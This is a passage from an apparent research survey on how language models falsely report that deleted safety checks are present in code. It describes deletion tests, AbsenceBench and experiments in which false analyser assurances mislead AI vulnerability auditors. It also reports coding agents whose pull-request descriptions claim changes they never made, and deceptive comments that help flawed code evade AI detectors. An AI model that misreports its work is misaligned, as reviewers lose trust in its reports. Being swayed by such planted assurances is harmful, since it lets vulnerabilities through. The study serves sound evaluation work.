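    free(e);
    audit_log("evicted", e->name);
}
```

The comment on the first line is out of date. `cache_remove` deletes the key from an index but doesn't release `e`. The flaw is in the last statement, which reads `e->name` after `free(e)` releases the memory. A model correctly reported a use-after-free, but it relied on the comment, treated `e` as already released by `cache_remove`, and placed the error at the `if` line. A second language model, asked to judge the explanation, also relied on the comment.

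VERA has the reviewing model fill in a structured record instead of writing prose. The record lists each pointer, each operation on it, whether the memory is allocated or released after each step, the paths the program can take, and the verdict. VERA then runs eight checks on the record, most of them with ordinary software. In the example, a parser lists the memory operations in the source and finds that the record omits `free(e)` and the read that follows. Another check flags that the record marks `e` as released at `cache_remove`, although nothing visible in that call releases it. A language model handles questions that need interpretation, such as whether a claim rests on an unsupported assumption.

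An invented check might still get through. Suppose the record described a path that continues only if `e` is not NULL, but the code had no such test. As the paper describes them, the parser compares variables and memory operations with the source, but not conditions, and the path check only confirms that the record declares every path it uses. Only the language model that looks for unsupported assumptions would then be able to catch the invented test. When the researchers inserted such assumptions into records, GPT-4.1 caught 20% to 47% of them, depending on the type of vulnerability, while Mistral Large caught at least 90%.

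VERA checked the reasoning of six models about 851 pairs of functions. Records with a correct verdict failed the checks about as often as those with a wrong one. For instance, 39% of each group contained a mistake about the state of memory, and errors in the list of variables and operations appeared in 51% of records with a correct verdict and 48% of those with a wrong one. A correct verdict was therefore almost no evidence that the reasoning was sound. These percentages include omissions, so they overstate how often the models said something false.

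The paper also reports that a language model acting as judge missed 87% of the flawed reasoning that VERA found. The comparison may not be fair, because the paper defines this baseline as a judge that reads free-form explanations instead of VERA's records, and some of the errors might not have been in those explanations. The paper doesn't count invented checks separately either. They could fall under several of VERA's categories, including unsupported assumptions and made-up paths.

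### A case with almost no false claims

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, report a much lower error rate. In a preliminary experiment, they asked the model deepseek-chat to work out step by step what 135 short Python programs would output. They translated the factual claims in its reasoning into a small formal language, with entries such as "this line runs" or "this loop repeats three times". This let them compare each claim with the program's structure or a record of a real run.

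This produced 1,257 labelled claims. Of the 337 about the program's structure, none was wrong. Of the 920 about a particular run, such as the value of a variable, about ten were wrong: 3.0% of 234 in one set of programs and 0.4% of 686 in the other. The mistakes included miscounted lengths, and several occurred in reasoning that still reached the correct answer.

With zero errors in 337 claims, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.9% at the usual 95% confidence level if the claims were independent. Claims about the same program aren't fully independent, so the real limit is probably somewhat higher, but it is still far below the other figures in this section.

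### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What the researchers examined | What counts as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Comments by three small models | The comment conflicts with the code | 24–27% of comments |
| *HalluJudge* | Comments by Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 | The change doesn't fully support every claim | 22% of comments |
| *Beyond True or False* | Correct verdicts by ten models | The root cause differs from the reference | 30% of correct verdicts |
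| Hu and colleagues | Explanations by four recent models | An unverifiable claim about conventions or unseen functions | 19–34% of responses |
| Liu and Gao | Reasoning by deepseek-chat about Python programs | The claim contradicts the program's structure | 0 of 337 claims |

Part of the gap arises because the first four rows count whole comments or explanations, while the last counts single claims. If each claim is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then a review with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. At 3% per claim, a review with 20 claims has a 46% chance of containing an error.

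The tasks also call for different statements. To predict what a program prints, a model follows the lines that are there and has little reason to mention a missing check. A reviewer has to judge whether the code is safe, which depends partly on what is missing. The formal language in the Python experiment covered things like branches and loop counts, so the 337 correct claims may include few or none about whether a protection exists.

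Length and context probably matter too. The Python programs were short and complete. The Atlassian changes averaged 52 changed lines across four files, and the annotators judged each comment against the change alone. A reviewer that sees only a fragment can either admit that it doesn't know the rest or guess, and any guess may lead to an unsupported claim.

The effect of the programming language is harder to isolate. The comments in *HalluJudge* covered five languages, and Liu and colleagues drew on a dataset with nine, but neither study gives error rates by language. C programmers manage memory themselves, so there are more checks to get wrong. But Liu and Gao also had deepseek-chat audit 30 pairs of C and C++ functions, and found that its claims about nearby code were "almost always correct", even though it judged only 10 pairs correctly. Its errors were mostly omissions and bad judgements.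 They give no count for this, so it is weaker evidence than the Python result, but it suggests that C alone doesn't make a model misread code.

Familiar-looking code may be easier to describe correctly. *Beyond True or False* tested this on 100 small C and C++ programs by renaming variables, inserting dead code and making other changes that don't affect behaviour. With the basic prompt, the models' average F1 for reasoning fell from about 53 to 27. An error rate measured on tidy textbook programs could therefore understate the rate on code with unusual names and a long history.

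How a study defines an error can change the measured error rate as much as any of the factors above. *HalluJudge* counts an unverifiable claim as an error, while Liu and colleagues label it "unsure". An omission can fail one of VERA's checks, but the Python experiment labelled only what the model wrote, so an omission couldn't count against the model.

A rate for false presence claims would also need a different denominator, one that counts only the cases in which a check is missing and the review mentions it. An audit of ordinary reviews also includes plenty of code that has the check, and there a model can't falsely claim that the check exists. None of the five studies reports how many of its cases had a missing check that the review mentioned.

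## Measuring the error by removing a check

Researchers can get enough cases of missing checks by deleting checks themselves and asking for a review of the code with and without each one.

### The deletion test

The test has five steps:

1. Take a function with a known check.
2. Delete that check and nothing else.
3. Confirm with a test or a proof that the function now behaves differently.
4. Ask the model for the same review of both versions, in separate conversations.
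5. Count how often the review reports the check in each version.

This function, again invented, takes money out of an account.

```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    if amount > account.balance:
        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
    account.balance -= amount
    return account.balance
```

Step 2 deletes the `if` line and the line below it. A request for 150 from a balance of 100 then leaves −50 instead of raising an error. If a review of the altered version includes the claim that the function refuses to overdraw the account, that is a false presence claim, and nobody has to search the code to establish that.

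Software can make such deletions automatically. *StaticFixer* (2023) describes procedures called RemoveGuard and RemoveSanitizer, which turn a safe program into an unsafe one by removing a single protection. If a guard shares its `if` statement with another condition, RemoveGuard deletes only the guard.

Step 3 is necessary because deleting a check sometimes changes almost nothing. Without its `if` line, the earlier example `read_row` still raises an `IndexError` on a request for row 3 of a three-row file, because Python lists do their own range check. The sentence "large indexes raise an error" would still be true, so a researcher would be wrong to count it as false.

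Existing tests may also miss the deletion. A test that withdraws 30 from a balance of 100 passes in both versions of `withdraw`. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) gives a real example of three programs by the model Kimi-2.6 that reassemble network messages from fragments without checking whether the fragments overlap. All three passed the full public test suite, yet 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. Only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded against three programs by the same model that had the check.

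*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) found a similar weakness in the tests of established projects. It tested models on tasks in which the developer's fix had removed code. Of 136 attempts, 86 passed the projects' tests, but only 57 of those also removed that code. The other 29 may include acceptable fixes, but they show that a test suite can pass whether or not a particular piece of code is there. The confirming test therefore has to use an input that the deleted check would have stopped.

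*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) presents LeanGuard, which uses a proof instead. A language model edits a list of facts about a function, and a theorem prover, Lean 4, determines whether those facts establish that the function is protected. If the proof succeeds for the intact version and fails for the altered one, the deletion probably removed the protection. However, the proof also fails when a question can't be settled from the function alone, and the facts partly depend on a language model, so a single input that gets through, such as the request for 150, is better evidence.

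Research on clinical notes suggests that many deletions will fail this step. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed facts from notes to test whether language models would notice. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed verification. Most of the rest failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. Programs are similarly redundant when a caller or a framework repeats a check.

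### Controls

The altered function is shorter than the intact one, and the model might respond to that rather than to the missing check. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, collected 5,705 pairs of flawed and fixed functions in C and C++. The fixed version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, so someone could identify the flawed one that often by always choosing the shorter. To help rule out an effect of length, a third version of each function keeps the check but loses two harmless lines, such as lines that write to a log, so that both edits are the same size. The review should report the check as often for this version as for the intact one.

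A comment such as `# never overdraw` or a function name such as `safe_withdraw` may remain after the check is deleted. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) changed a function that printed customers' wallet balances so that it printed their shopping carts, but left the label "Wallet: " in place. GPT-4 still wrote that the function printed wallet balances. Researchers should run the deletion test once with these clues and once without them. The first run is closer to everyday code, while the second measures what the model does with only the code itself.

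A model can write a different review each time, so one review per version isn't enough. Cichoń and Dmitruk took three verdicts on each function and used the majority. A majority vote is reasonable for verdicts, but it would hide many false presence claims. If a model makes the claim in 15% of reviews of every altered function, the claim will appear in at least two of three reviews only about 6% of the time. Counting every review is better, with reviews of the same function treated as related when calculating the margin of error.

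A model that has memorised the original code from its training data may describe that version instead of the one with the check removed. Cichoń and Dmitruk could not exclude this for four of the five published benchmarks they used, because those four are public and older than every model in the study. Code written for the test and not yet published avoids this problem.

The review may also not mention the check, which is neither a correct report nor a false one. Researchers should therefore record whether each review reports the check as present, reports it as missing or doesn't mention it. They could instead ask the model "Does this function compare the amount with the balance?", but the question draws attention to the check, so the model's answers might differ from what it writes in an open review.

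In self-review, the model wrote the code, so the original draft may still be in the conversation, including the deleted check. If the model then says the code contains the check, it may be describing the draft rather than the code under review. Researchers can avoid this by replacing the draft in the conversation with the altered version, or by starting a new conversation.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers test 200 pairs, with one review of each version. The reviews report the check in 190 intact functions (95%) and in 30 altered ones (15%). The false presence rate is therefore 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%.

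Both percentages are needed to judge whether a model can tell the versions apart, because a model that reports the check in 95% of intact functions might be reading carefully or might write the same sentence about every function. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the ability to tell the versions apart from the tendency to say yes. It assumes that each function gives the model some amount of evidence for a check, and that the model reports the check when the evidence exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the amount of evidence follows a bell curve for each version, with a higher average for intact functions.

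Let H be the share of intact functions in which the review reports the check, and F the share of altered ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.645. The sensitivity, called d-prime, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1.645 − (−1.036) ≈ 2.68

At a d-prime of 0, the model reports the check equally often in the version that contains it and the version that doesn't. A d-prime of 2.68 is high because the curves for the two versions overlap only a little.

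The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (1.645 − 1.036) ≈ −0.30

A negative criterion means that the threshold is below the midpoint, so the model is biased towards reporting a check. A model with the same sensitivity and no bias would report the check in about 91% of intact functions and 9% of altered ones. The bias therefore raises false reports of the check by six percentage points and correct reports by four. By contrast, a model that reported the check in 95% of intact functions and 95% of altered ones would have a d-prime of 0 and a criterion of −1.64.

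A developer who reads a review wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that a reported check is missing. This also depends on q, the share of functions that lack the check:

P(missing | reported) = qF / [qF + (1 − q)H]

Suppose 100 of 2,000 functions (5%) lack the check, and reviews report it for 15 of those 100 and for 1,805 of the other 1,900. Then 15 of the 1,820 reported checks are missing, or about 0.8%. If half of the functions lack the check and reviews report it at the same rates, they report it for 150 of the 1,000 functions without it and 950 of the 1,000 with it. In that case, 150 of the 1,100 reported checks are missing, or about 13.6%.

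The model is equally good at reading code in both cases. In an audit of mostly sound code, the false claim rate could be below 1% even though about one in seven reviews of code with a missing check reports that the check is there. The real rate in self-review could also differ from the 15%, because a model may forget a check in the same functions where it is most likely to assume that the check exists.

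The same formulas can be applied to Cichoń and Dmitruk's results, although those are verdicts on whether a function is vulnerable, not claims about checks. H is the share of flawed functions that the model called vulnerable, and F is the share of fixed functions that it called vulnerable. The last two columns are calculated from the outcomes that Cichoń and Dmitruk report for 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Flawed version called vulnerable | Fixed version called vulnerable | d′ | c |
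|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.0% | 55.2% | 0.42 | −0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 83.8% | 0.49 | −1.23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.4% | 56.7% | 0.62 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51.3% | 44.5% | 0.17 | 0.05 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 have similar sensitivities, but GPT-5.2 is much more biased towards answering "vulnerable". That bias gives it the highest F1 in the table, 0.67 against 0.63 for Claude Opus 4.8. The paper's main objection to F1 is that such a bias can raise it. The low sensitivities agree with the older paired test in *To Err is Machine*, though some pairs may be impossible to judge from the function alone. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't measure how well people judge these pairs.

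### AbsenceBench

The best-known test of whether models notice deleted text is *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025). It gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about 10% of its elements removed, and asked them to list what was missing rather than to write a review. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests (proposed changes to a program).

For the pull requests, the researchers took changes with 10 to 200 added or deleted lines from 20 popular projects. They removed only lines that occurred once in the change, so each omission had a single right answer. The prompt described a developer who had edited the project's history and wanted to know whether any changed lines were missing.

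These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100. "Thinking" means that the model could reason at length before it answered.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

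The 40.0 was the best score on pull requests, although a simple program could solve the task by comparing the two texts. Additions were much easier to find. When the researchers inserted lines about Harry Potter into the pull requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking scored 97.1, compared with 35.7 for omissions. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a line about Harry Potter stands out in code far more than an ordinary extra line would.

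Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on earlier text. At each step the model computes a query, compares it with a key for every token it has read, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. A deleted line has no tokens, so it has no keys for the query to match.

To test this idea, they put the marker "<missing line>" wherever they had removed something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on pull requests rose from 35.7 to 64.9, GPT-4.1-mini's from 31.3 to 46.8, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 29.0 to 46.8. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help a person comparing two printouts too.

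The scores for numbers are harder to reconcile with the attention explanation. A missing number has no key either, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) found almost all of them in texts about as long as the pull requests. Something else about the pull requests must have made them difficult. Cichoń and Dmitruk's work also suggests that noticing the difference isn't the only obstacle. They trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations, and it picked out the flawed version in a median of 78% of pairs of nearly equal length. The six models they compared this way gave verdicts at or near chance. The classifier mostly depended on code that the fix had added, and the researchers didn't test whether the models use that information.

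*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on attention. A reviewer can question an item that is present, but to find a missing one, the reviewer must first think of what should be there. This applies to people as well as models. The explanation can't account for the low scores on AbsenceBench, where the original text lists everything that should be there, but it fits code review well because a function doesn't come with a list of the checks it needs.

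Access to the original is also the main reason not to apply AbsenceBench's scores to code review. A reviewer of new code usually sees only one version, and Fu and colleagues expect models to do worse without the original. *AttackonCTF* (2026) makes the same point about hardware designs. Its detectors found 75% to 83% of planted flaws when they had the original design, but companies normally have no clean original to compare with. Also, a model that fails to list a missing line hasn't claimed that the line is there, so AbsenceBench's scores don't measure the false presence rate.

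These scores all come from models released by spring 2025. In June 2026, the leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still showed the original 14 models and the same top scores, so it is unclear how much newer models have improved.

### The closest published tests

No published study appears to have run the deletion test on code reviews, including self-reviews. In the closest test on code, Khatib and colleagues asked models to explain programs in plain English. They changed a value, an operator or a statement in each program and compared the explanations of the original and altered versions by hand. A model passed if they could identify the change from the two explanations.

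GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) passed 49.3% of the time on 150 altered versions of 50 short Python programs, and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) passed 85.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 did worst on changes to statements, missing 12 of 50. These changes include deleting, duplicating and reordering statements, and the paper gives no separate rate for deletions.

One of GPT-4's errors is very similar to a false presence claim. The researchers deleted the line `j += 1` from a merge sort, and GPT-4 still wrote that the program increased the index. Other failures were explanations that were not false but were too vague to mention the altered part. GPT-5.2's failure rate of 14.7% is therefore an upper limit on how often it described deleted code as still present. The programs tested were much simpler than most that need a review. This difference could matter, since GPT-4's pass rate on another set of programs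 fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for programs that run several threads at once.

Fox and colleagues' study of clinical notes is closer in design, because each altered note has an unaltered version and the judge is given only one of them at a time, along with a transcript of the consultation. They tested eight set-ups in which a language model was the judge. When the altered note contained an added or changed fact, the judges scored it below the unaltered version in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the set-up. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Doctors may not share this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

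## Why a model may supply a missing check

Several things may lead a model to describe a check that the code does not contain. The check may be common in similar code, or a name or comment may suggest that it is present. In self-review, the model may have planned the check earlier in the same conversation. Models may also accept reassuring statements more readily than worrying ones. These are all hypotheses, and a version of the deletion test could provide evidence against each one.

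| Possible cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar code usually has the check | More false presence claims about common checks than about rare ones | Equal rates for common and rare checks |
| A name, comment or docstring promises the check | Fewer false presence claims once the promise is gone | The same rate with and without the promise |
| The model's earlier plan is still in the conversation | Fewer false presence claims once the plan alone is gone | The same rate with and without the plan |
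| Models readily accept reassurance | Models repeat a false "the check exists" more often than a false "the check is missing" | Models repeat both equally often |

Several causes could act in the same review. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as predicting a program's output or judging someone else's code.

### Expectation from similar code

Language models learn from large amounts of code, and code is repetitive. Most functions that withdraw money compare the amount with the balance. When a model reviews a version of `withdraw` without that comparison, its training may still make it likely to write that the function "raises an error if funds are insufficient". GPT-4's mistake about the merge sort fits this explanation, because a merge sort normally contains a line like the one Khatib and colleagues deleted.

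*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a model that supplied a missing check in code rather than in a review. The model had to write a harness, a small program that calls a driver so that an analyser can examine the driver. It correctly let an index take any value, but then added a bounds check before the call. This check would limit the analyser to in-bounds values, which could hide a flaw in the driver.

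Familiar code can also lead a model to make mistakes. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4 and CodeLlama, on completing bug-prone code. Of the bugs they wrote, 44% were identical to past bugs. These are older models, and they were writing code, not reviewing it. The result also suggests that expectation can have the opposite effect, since a model that has mostly seen a function without a check may not expect one.

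A model might also assume that a check is in its usual place. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a C loop with the condition `str[i] != 0 && i < len`. C evaluates the left half first, so the program reads `str[i]` before it compares `i` with `len`. If the loop starts at or beyond `len`, the first read is out of bounds. A language-model agent answered a question about this code incorrectly, and the paper attributes the error to false assumptions about what the code does. Programmers normally put the comparison first. The agent may have assumed that order, or it may have misread the line.

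None of these studies compared common checks with rare ones. Accuracy on textbook code can't settle the question either, because such code usually contains the line a model would expect. This may partly explain why deepseek-chat made no mistakes about the structure of short Python programs.

### Names, comments and docstrings

A function name like `safe_withdraw` implies a check, and a comment or docstring (a description at the top of a function) can describe one in a full sentence. These words normally don't affect what the program does, but the model reads them and the code as one text.

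Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, changed the names in programs without changing what the programs did. They replaced the original names with similar ones, then with empty placeholders such as `var0`, and finally with names from an unrelated program. They tested eight models on tasks such as summarising code and matching it with a description. The models generally did worse as the names became less informative, and misleading names often shifted their answers towards what the names suggested. Neither different prompts nor extra training removed the effect. The models included GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, so they are well behind current ones.

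Names mattered less in a control task where the models could work out the answer from nearby code. One nearby line can confirm that a check exists, but not that it is missing. A misleading name might therefore cause models to report a missing check as present more often than they report an existing check as missing, though Shen and colleagues didn't test this.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, studied functions whose names or comments contradict their code. They wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In the first version, the code and its description agreed. In the second, they changed a word in the name or comment, for example from "even" to "odd". In the third, they kept the words and changed the code. Four small models had to predict what each version would output.

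| Model | Correct when words and code agree | Correct after a change to the words | Correct after a change to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

The average drop was 39.7 percentage points. Many of the wrong answers were exactly what the misleading words implied, and these made up as much as 49% of all answers, depending on the model and the type of change. However, the researchers required each conflict to affect at least one of the four models, so the drop overstates the effect of an average misleading comment.

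The third version most resembles a deleted check because the code changes while the description stays the same. It also caused the larger average drop, 43 points compared with 37 when the words were changed. The altered code conflicts with its description and probably also with how such functions are usually written, so patterns learned from similar code may have added to the effect.

The researchers used activation patching to test whether the changed word influenced the answer. They recorded a model's internal state at one word in one version, inserted it into a run on another version, and measured how far the model's preference moved from one answer to the other. The influence appeared at the changed word in the early layers, then at a few other words in the middle layers, and finally at the point where the model produces its answer. This is good evidence that the conflicting word or code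 helps cause the error, although it doesn't explain the whole computation.

The same models also wrote tests for the functions, and between 18% and 42% of the expected results in those tests followed the misleading description. Running such a test could expose a missing check, which a sentence in a review based on the same description would not do. For example, if a docstring says that `withdraw` refuses an overdraft but the code has no such check, a test that expects a refusal will fail.

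Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that reasoning models gave wrong answers with high confidence more often when names were misleading. Liu and Gao cite two studies of comments. In one, comments that falsely claimed the code was safe helped vulnerable code get past language-model detectors. In the other, by Thornton, hostile comments had no significant effect on leading models in a benchmark of 100 samples. Thornton's result doesn't rule out comments as a cause, because an honest but outdated docstring might attract less suspicion than a comment written to deceive.

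### The model's own plan

In self-review, the model usually wrote the docstring as well as the code, so the docstring may describe a check that the model planned but left out of the code. The same plan can appear more explicitly in the conversation. An agent might write "I will validate the amount, then update the balance", and then only update the balance. The plan is still in the model's input when the review begins, and the review may describe the plan instead of the code.

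A plan could also improve a review. It lists checks that ought to exist, so a model that compares the list with the code has a good chance of noticing a missing one. Removing the plan may therefore not reduce false claims that a check is present.

Coding agents sometimes describe work they haven't done. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Using an automatic score, they identified a serious mismatch in 406 of them (1.7%), with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. They also classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. In the most common type (45.4%), the description claimed changes the agent hadn't made.

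The 45.4% is a share of mismatches, not of all descriptions. The 1.7% is rough, because the score missed 45% of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. The score was based on the description's length, the types of file mentioned and the type of task, so a single false sentence about a check would rarely affect it. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally matched their changes closely in meaning, but a measure of overall similarity could also miss one false sentence.

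Some of the false descriptions may have been plans. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This suggests that some agents wrote the description first and never finished the work, rather than misreading finished code.

Song's comparison of sessions comes closer to testing the plan's effect, because a fresh conversation removes the plan. The review in the fresh session did better than a second review in the old one, but the two reviews also differed in language. A fresh session also removes abandoned drafts and any sign that the model wrote the work, so self-attribution bias (a tendency to rate work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own) could also explain the result. To isolate the plan's effect, researchers would have to delete the plan and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged.

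### False assurances and false alarms

Liu and Gao's main experiment directly tested how models respond to a false statement that a check exists. They built an analyser that lists the risky operations in a C or C++ function, such as reading from an array. For each operation, the analyser's notes state which conditions are certain to hold and what the function fails to guarantee. Models then judged vulnerable and patched versions of the same functions with six kinds of notes.

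| Notes | Content |
|---|---|
| None | The function alone |
| All true notes | Everything the analyser reported |
| Relevant true notes | Only the operations affected by the fix |
| Irrelevant true notes | Only concerns about other operations |
| False assurance | A vulnerable function with an invented guarantee that the missing check exists |
| False alarm | A patched function with an invented warning, usually that the added check is missing |

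Each false assurance cited a particular line, so the model could refute it by reading the function. For example, according to one note, the code checked `pps_id >= 0` on line 12, but line 12 was `return -1;`.

The study covered 916 pairs of functions, eleven model configurations from four companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI) and 16,572 audits. The comparison of notes used 187 of the pairs, and the rest were used to develop and test remedies. Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, which was not significant.

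Liu and Gao measured the effect of a false note by comparing it with true notes about the same operations. These are the results for the first four configurations, where "disputed" means that the answer called a note wrong.

| Model | Vulnerable functions found: true notes → false assurance | Patched functions cleared: true notes → false alarm | False assurances disputed | False alarms disputed |
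|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% | 28% | 80% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% | 14% | 49% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% | 7% | 26% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% | 45% | 36% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had found with true notes, and found one that it had missed with true notes. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was similar but wasn't statistically significant, because it was measured on only 29 functions. False alarms made deepseek-chat and deepseek-flash more accurate. The alarm directed the model to an operation, and the model often found the check there and judged the function safe.

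Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them: 19 points each for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. Most configurations disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances; the exceptions were qwen-plus and kimi-k2.6.

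These drops probably overstate how much a false assurance misleads a model compared with no notes. The true notes on a vulnerable function warn about the missing protection, so replacing them with false ones also removes a correct warning. Relevant true notes had raised deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions by about 6 points over no notes. That gain wasn't significant and was measured on a slightly different set of functions, but it suggests that losing the warning could account for around half of the 11-point drop.

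Accuracy has another weakness as a measure. A model that calls almost everything vulnerable can't move much further in that direction, whatever the notes claim. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

Δ<sub>as</sub> = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

Δ<sub>al</sub> = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

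A = Δ<sub>as</sub> − Δ<sub>al</sub>

The asymmetry, A, is positive when false assurances influence a model more than false alarms do. It averaged +0.13 for the first four configurations and +0.16 for the seven new models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. It was positive for six of the seven. The exception, kimi-k2.6, classified most functions as vulnerable regardless of the notes.

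The two parts of A contributed differently in each group. In the new models, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. In the first four models, the corresponding shifts were 0.03 and 0.10. The asymmetry therefore comes partly from models rejecting false alarms, as well as from models accepting false assurances.

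Liu and Gao fixed the hypothesis and the analysis before they ran the seven new models, which makes this result stronger than the first. They published the record of that decision only after collecting the data, so outsiders cannot verify when they made it.

### Misreading the code or not looking

Liu and Gao suggest that a warning about a missing check prompts the model to look for it, while an assurance that the check exists leads the model to move on without looking. Some answers repeated the assurance as a fact ("the static analysis notes confirm ..."). The researchers say their data fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Models trained to be agreeable may also accept statements that reduce their work, and a prompt about security may lead a model to give warnings more weight.

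Early audits of 30 pairs with deepseek-chat led the researchers towards this view. Most of the errors were omissions and bad judgements rather than false claims about nearby code. In several cases the model also abandoned its own correct judgement to follow a note. It judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them. When the researchers turned the notes into a checklist, it judged only 5 or 6 correctly, because it called more functions safe after working through the list.

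If that pattern holds more widely, most missed checks happen because the model didn't look, and few because it misdescribed a line. Misreadings do happen, though. The reasoning errors listed in Hu and colleagues' study include a model's claim that an error path runs when a pointer isn't NULL, although the code tests that it is NULL.

False assurances might also be harder to refute, since the model has to show that something is absent. To test this, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the notes in a separate call and asked it to compare every claim with the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, and wrongly rejected only 2% of the true statements that a condition held. The results were less even by function. Among 57 pairs, it refuted every false assurance in 36 of the vulnerable functions and every false alarm in 48 of the patched ones. So deepseek-chat could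 refute most false assurances when asked, but the difficulty of refuting them may still explain part of the gap. The false assurances also cited specific lines, which probably made them easier to refute than a vague claim such as "the input is validated".

Another result from the same test is more relevant to false presence claims. The notes included 488 concerns that correctly identified something the function didn't guarantee, and the model classified 45% of these as contradicted by the code. Liu and Gao interpret this as general scepticism towards alarms, but rejecting a true statement that a protection is missing often amounts to claiming that it exists. The 45% isn't a false presence rate, because some concerns weren't about checks (some were about unreleased memory, for example) and the analyser may have missed protections that the model detected. Reassurance can't explain these answers,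 because these notes raised concerns, but expectations from similar code might.

### Checking the notes in a separate call

If models accept assurances because they don't look at the code, making them look should help. Instructions in the review prompt did not reliably do this. The best instruction presented each assurance as a claim to verify, and it raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On 192 new pairs, the gain shrank to 7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Printing the cited line next to each note didn't help either, even though the line contradicted the note.

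Liu and Gao then used a separate call to compare each note with the code and gave the results to the audit, listing refuted notes as contradicted by the code. They fixed this procedure in advance and tested it once on 300 new pairs. Under false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rose significantly, from 54% to 66%, and its accuracy with relevant true notes didn't change. Qwen-plus's detection rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but neither change was significant.

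Removing misplaced trust may not account for all of the 12-point gain, because false assurances had lowered deepseek-chat's detection on these new pairs by only 6 points compared with true notes. A list of refuted assurances is also a hint, since it identifies the operations that lack a check. An earlier comparison supports this explanation, as listing the refuted notes gained 13 points, while removing them without listing them gained only 6.

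### Reassuring context

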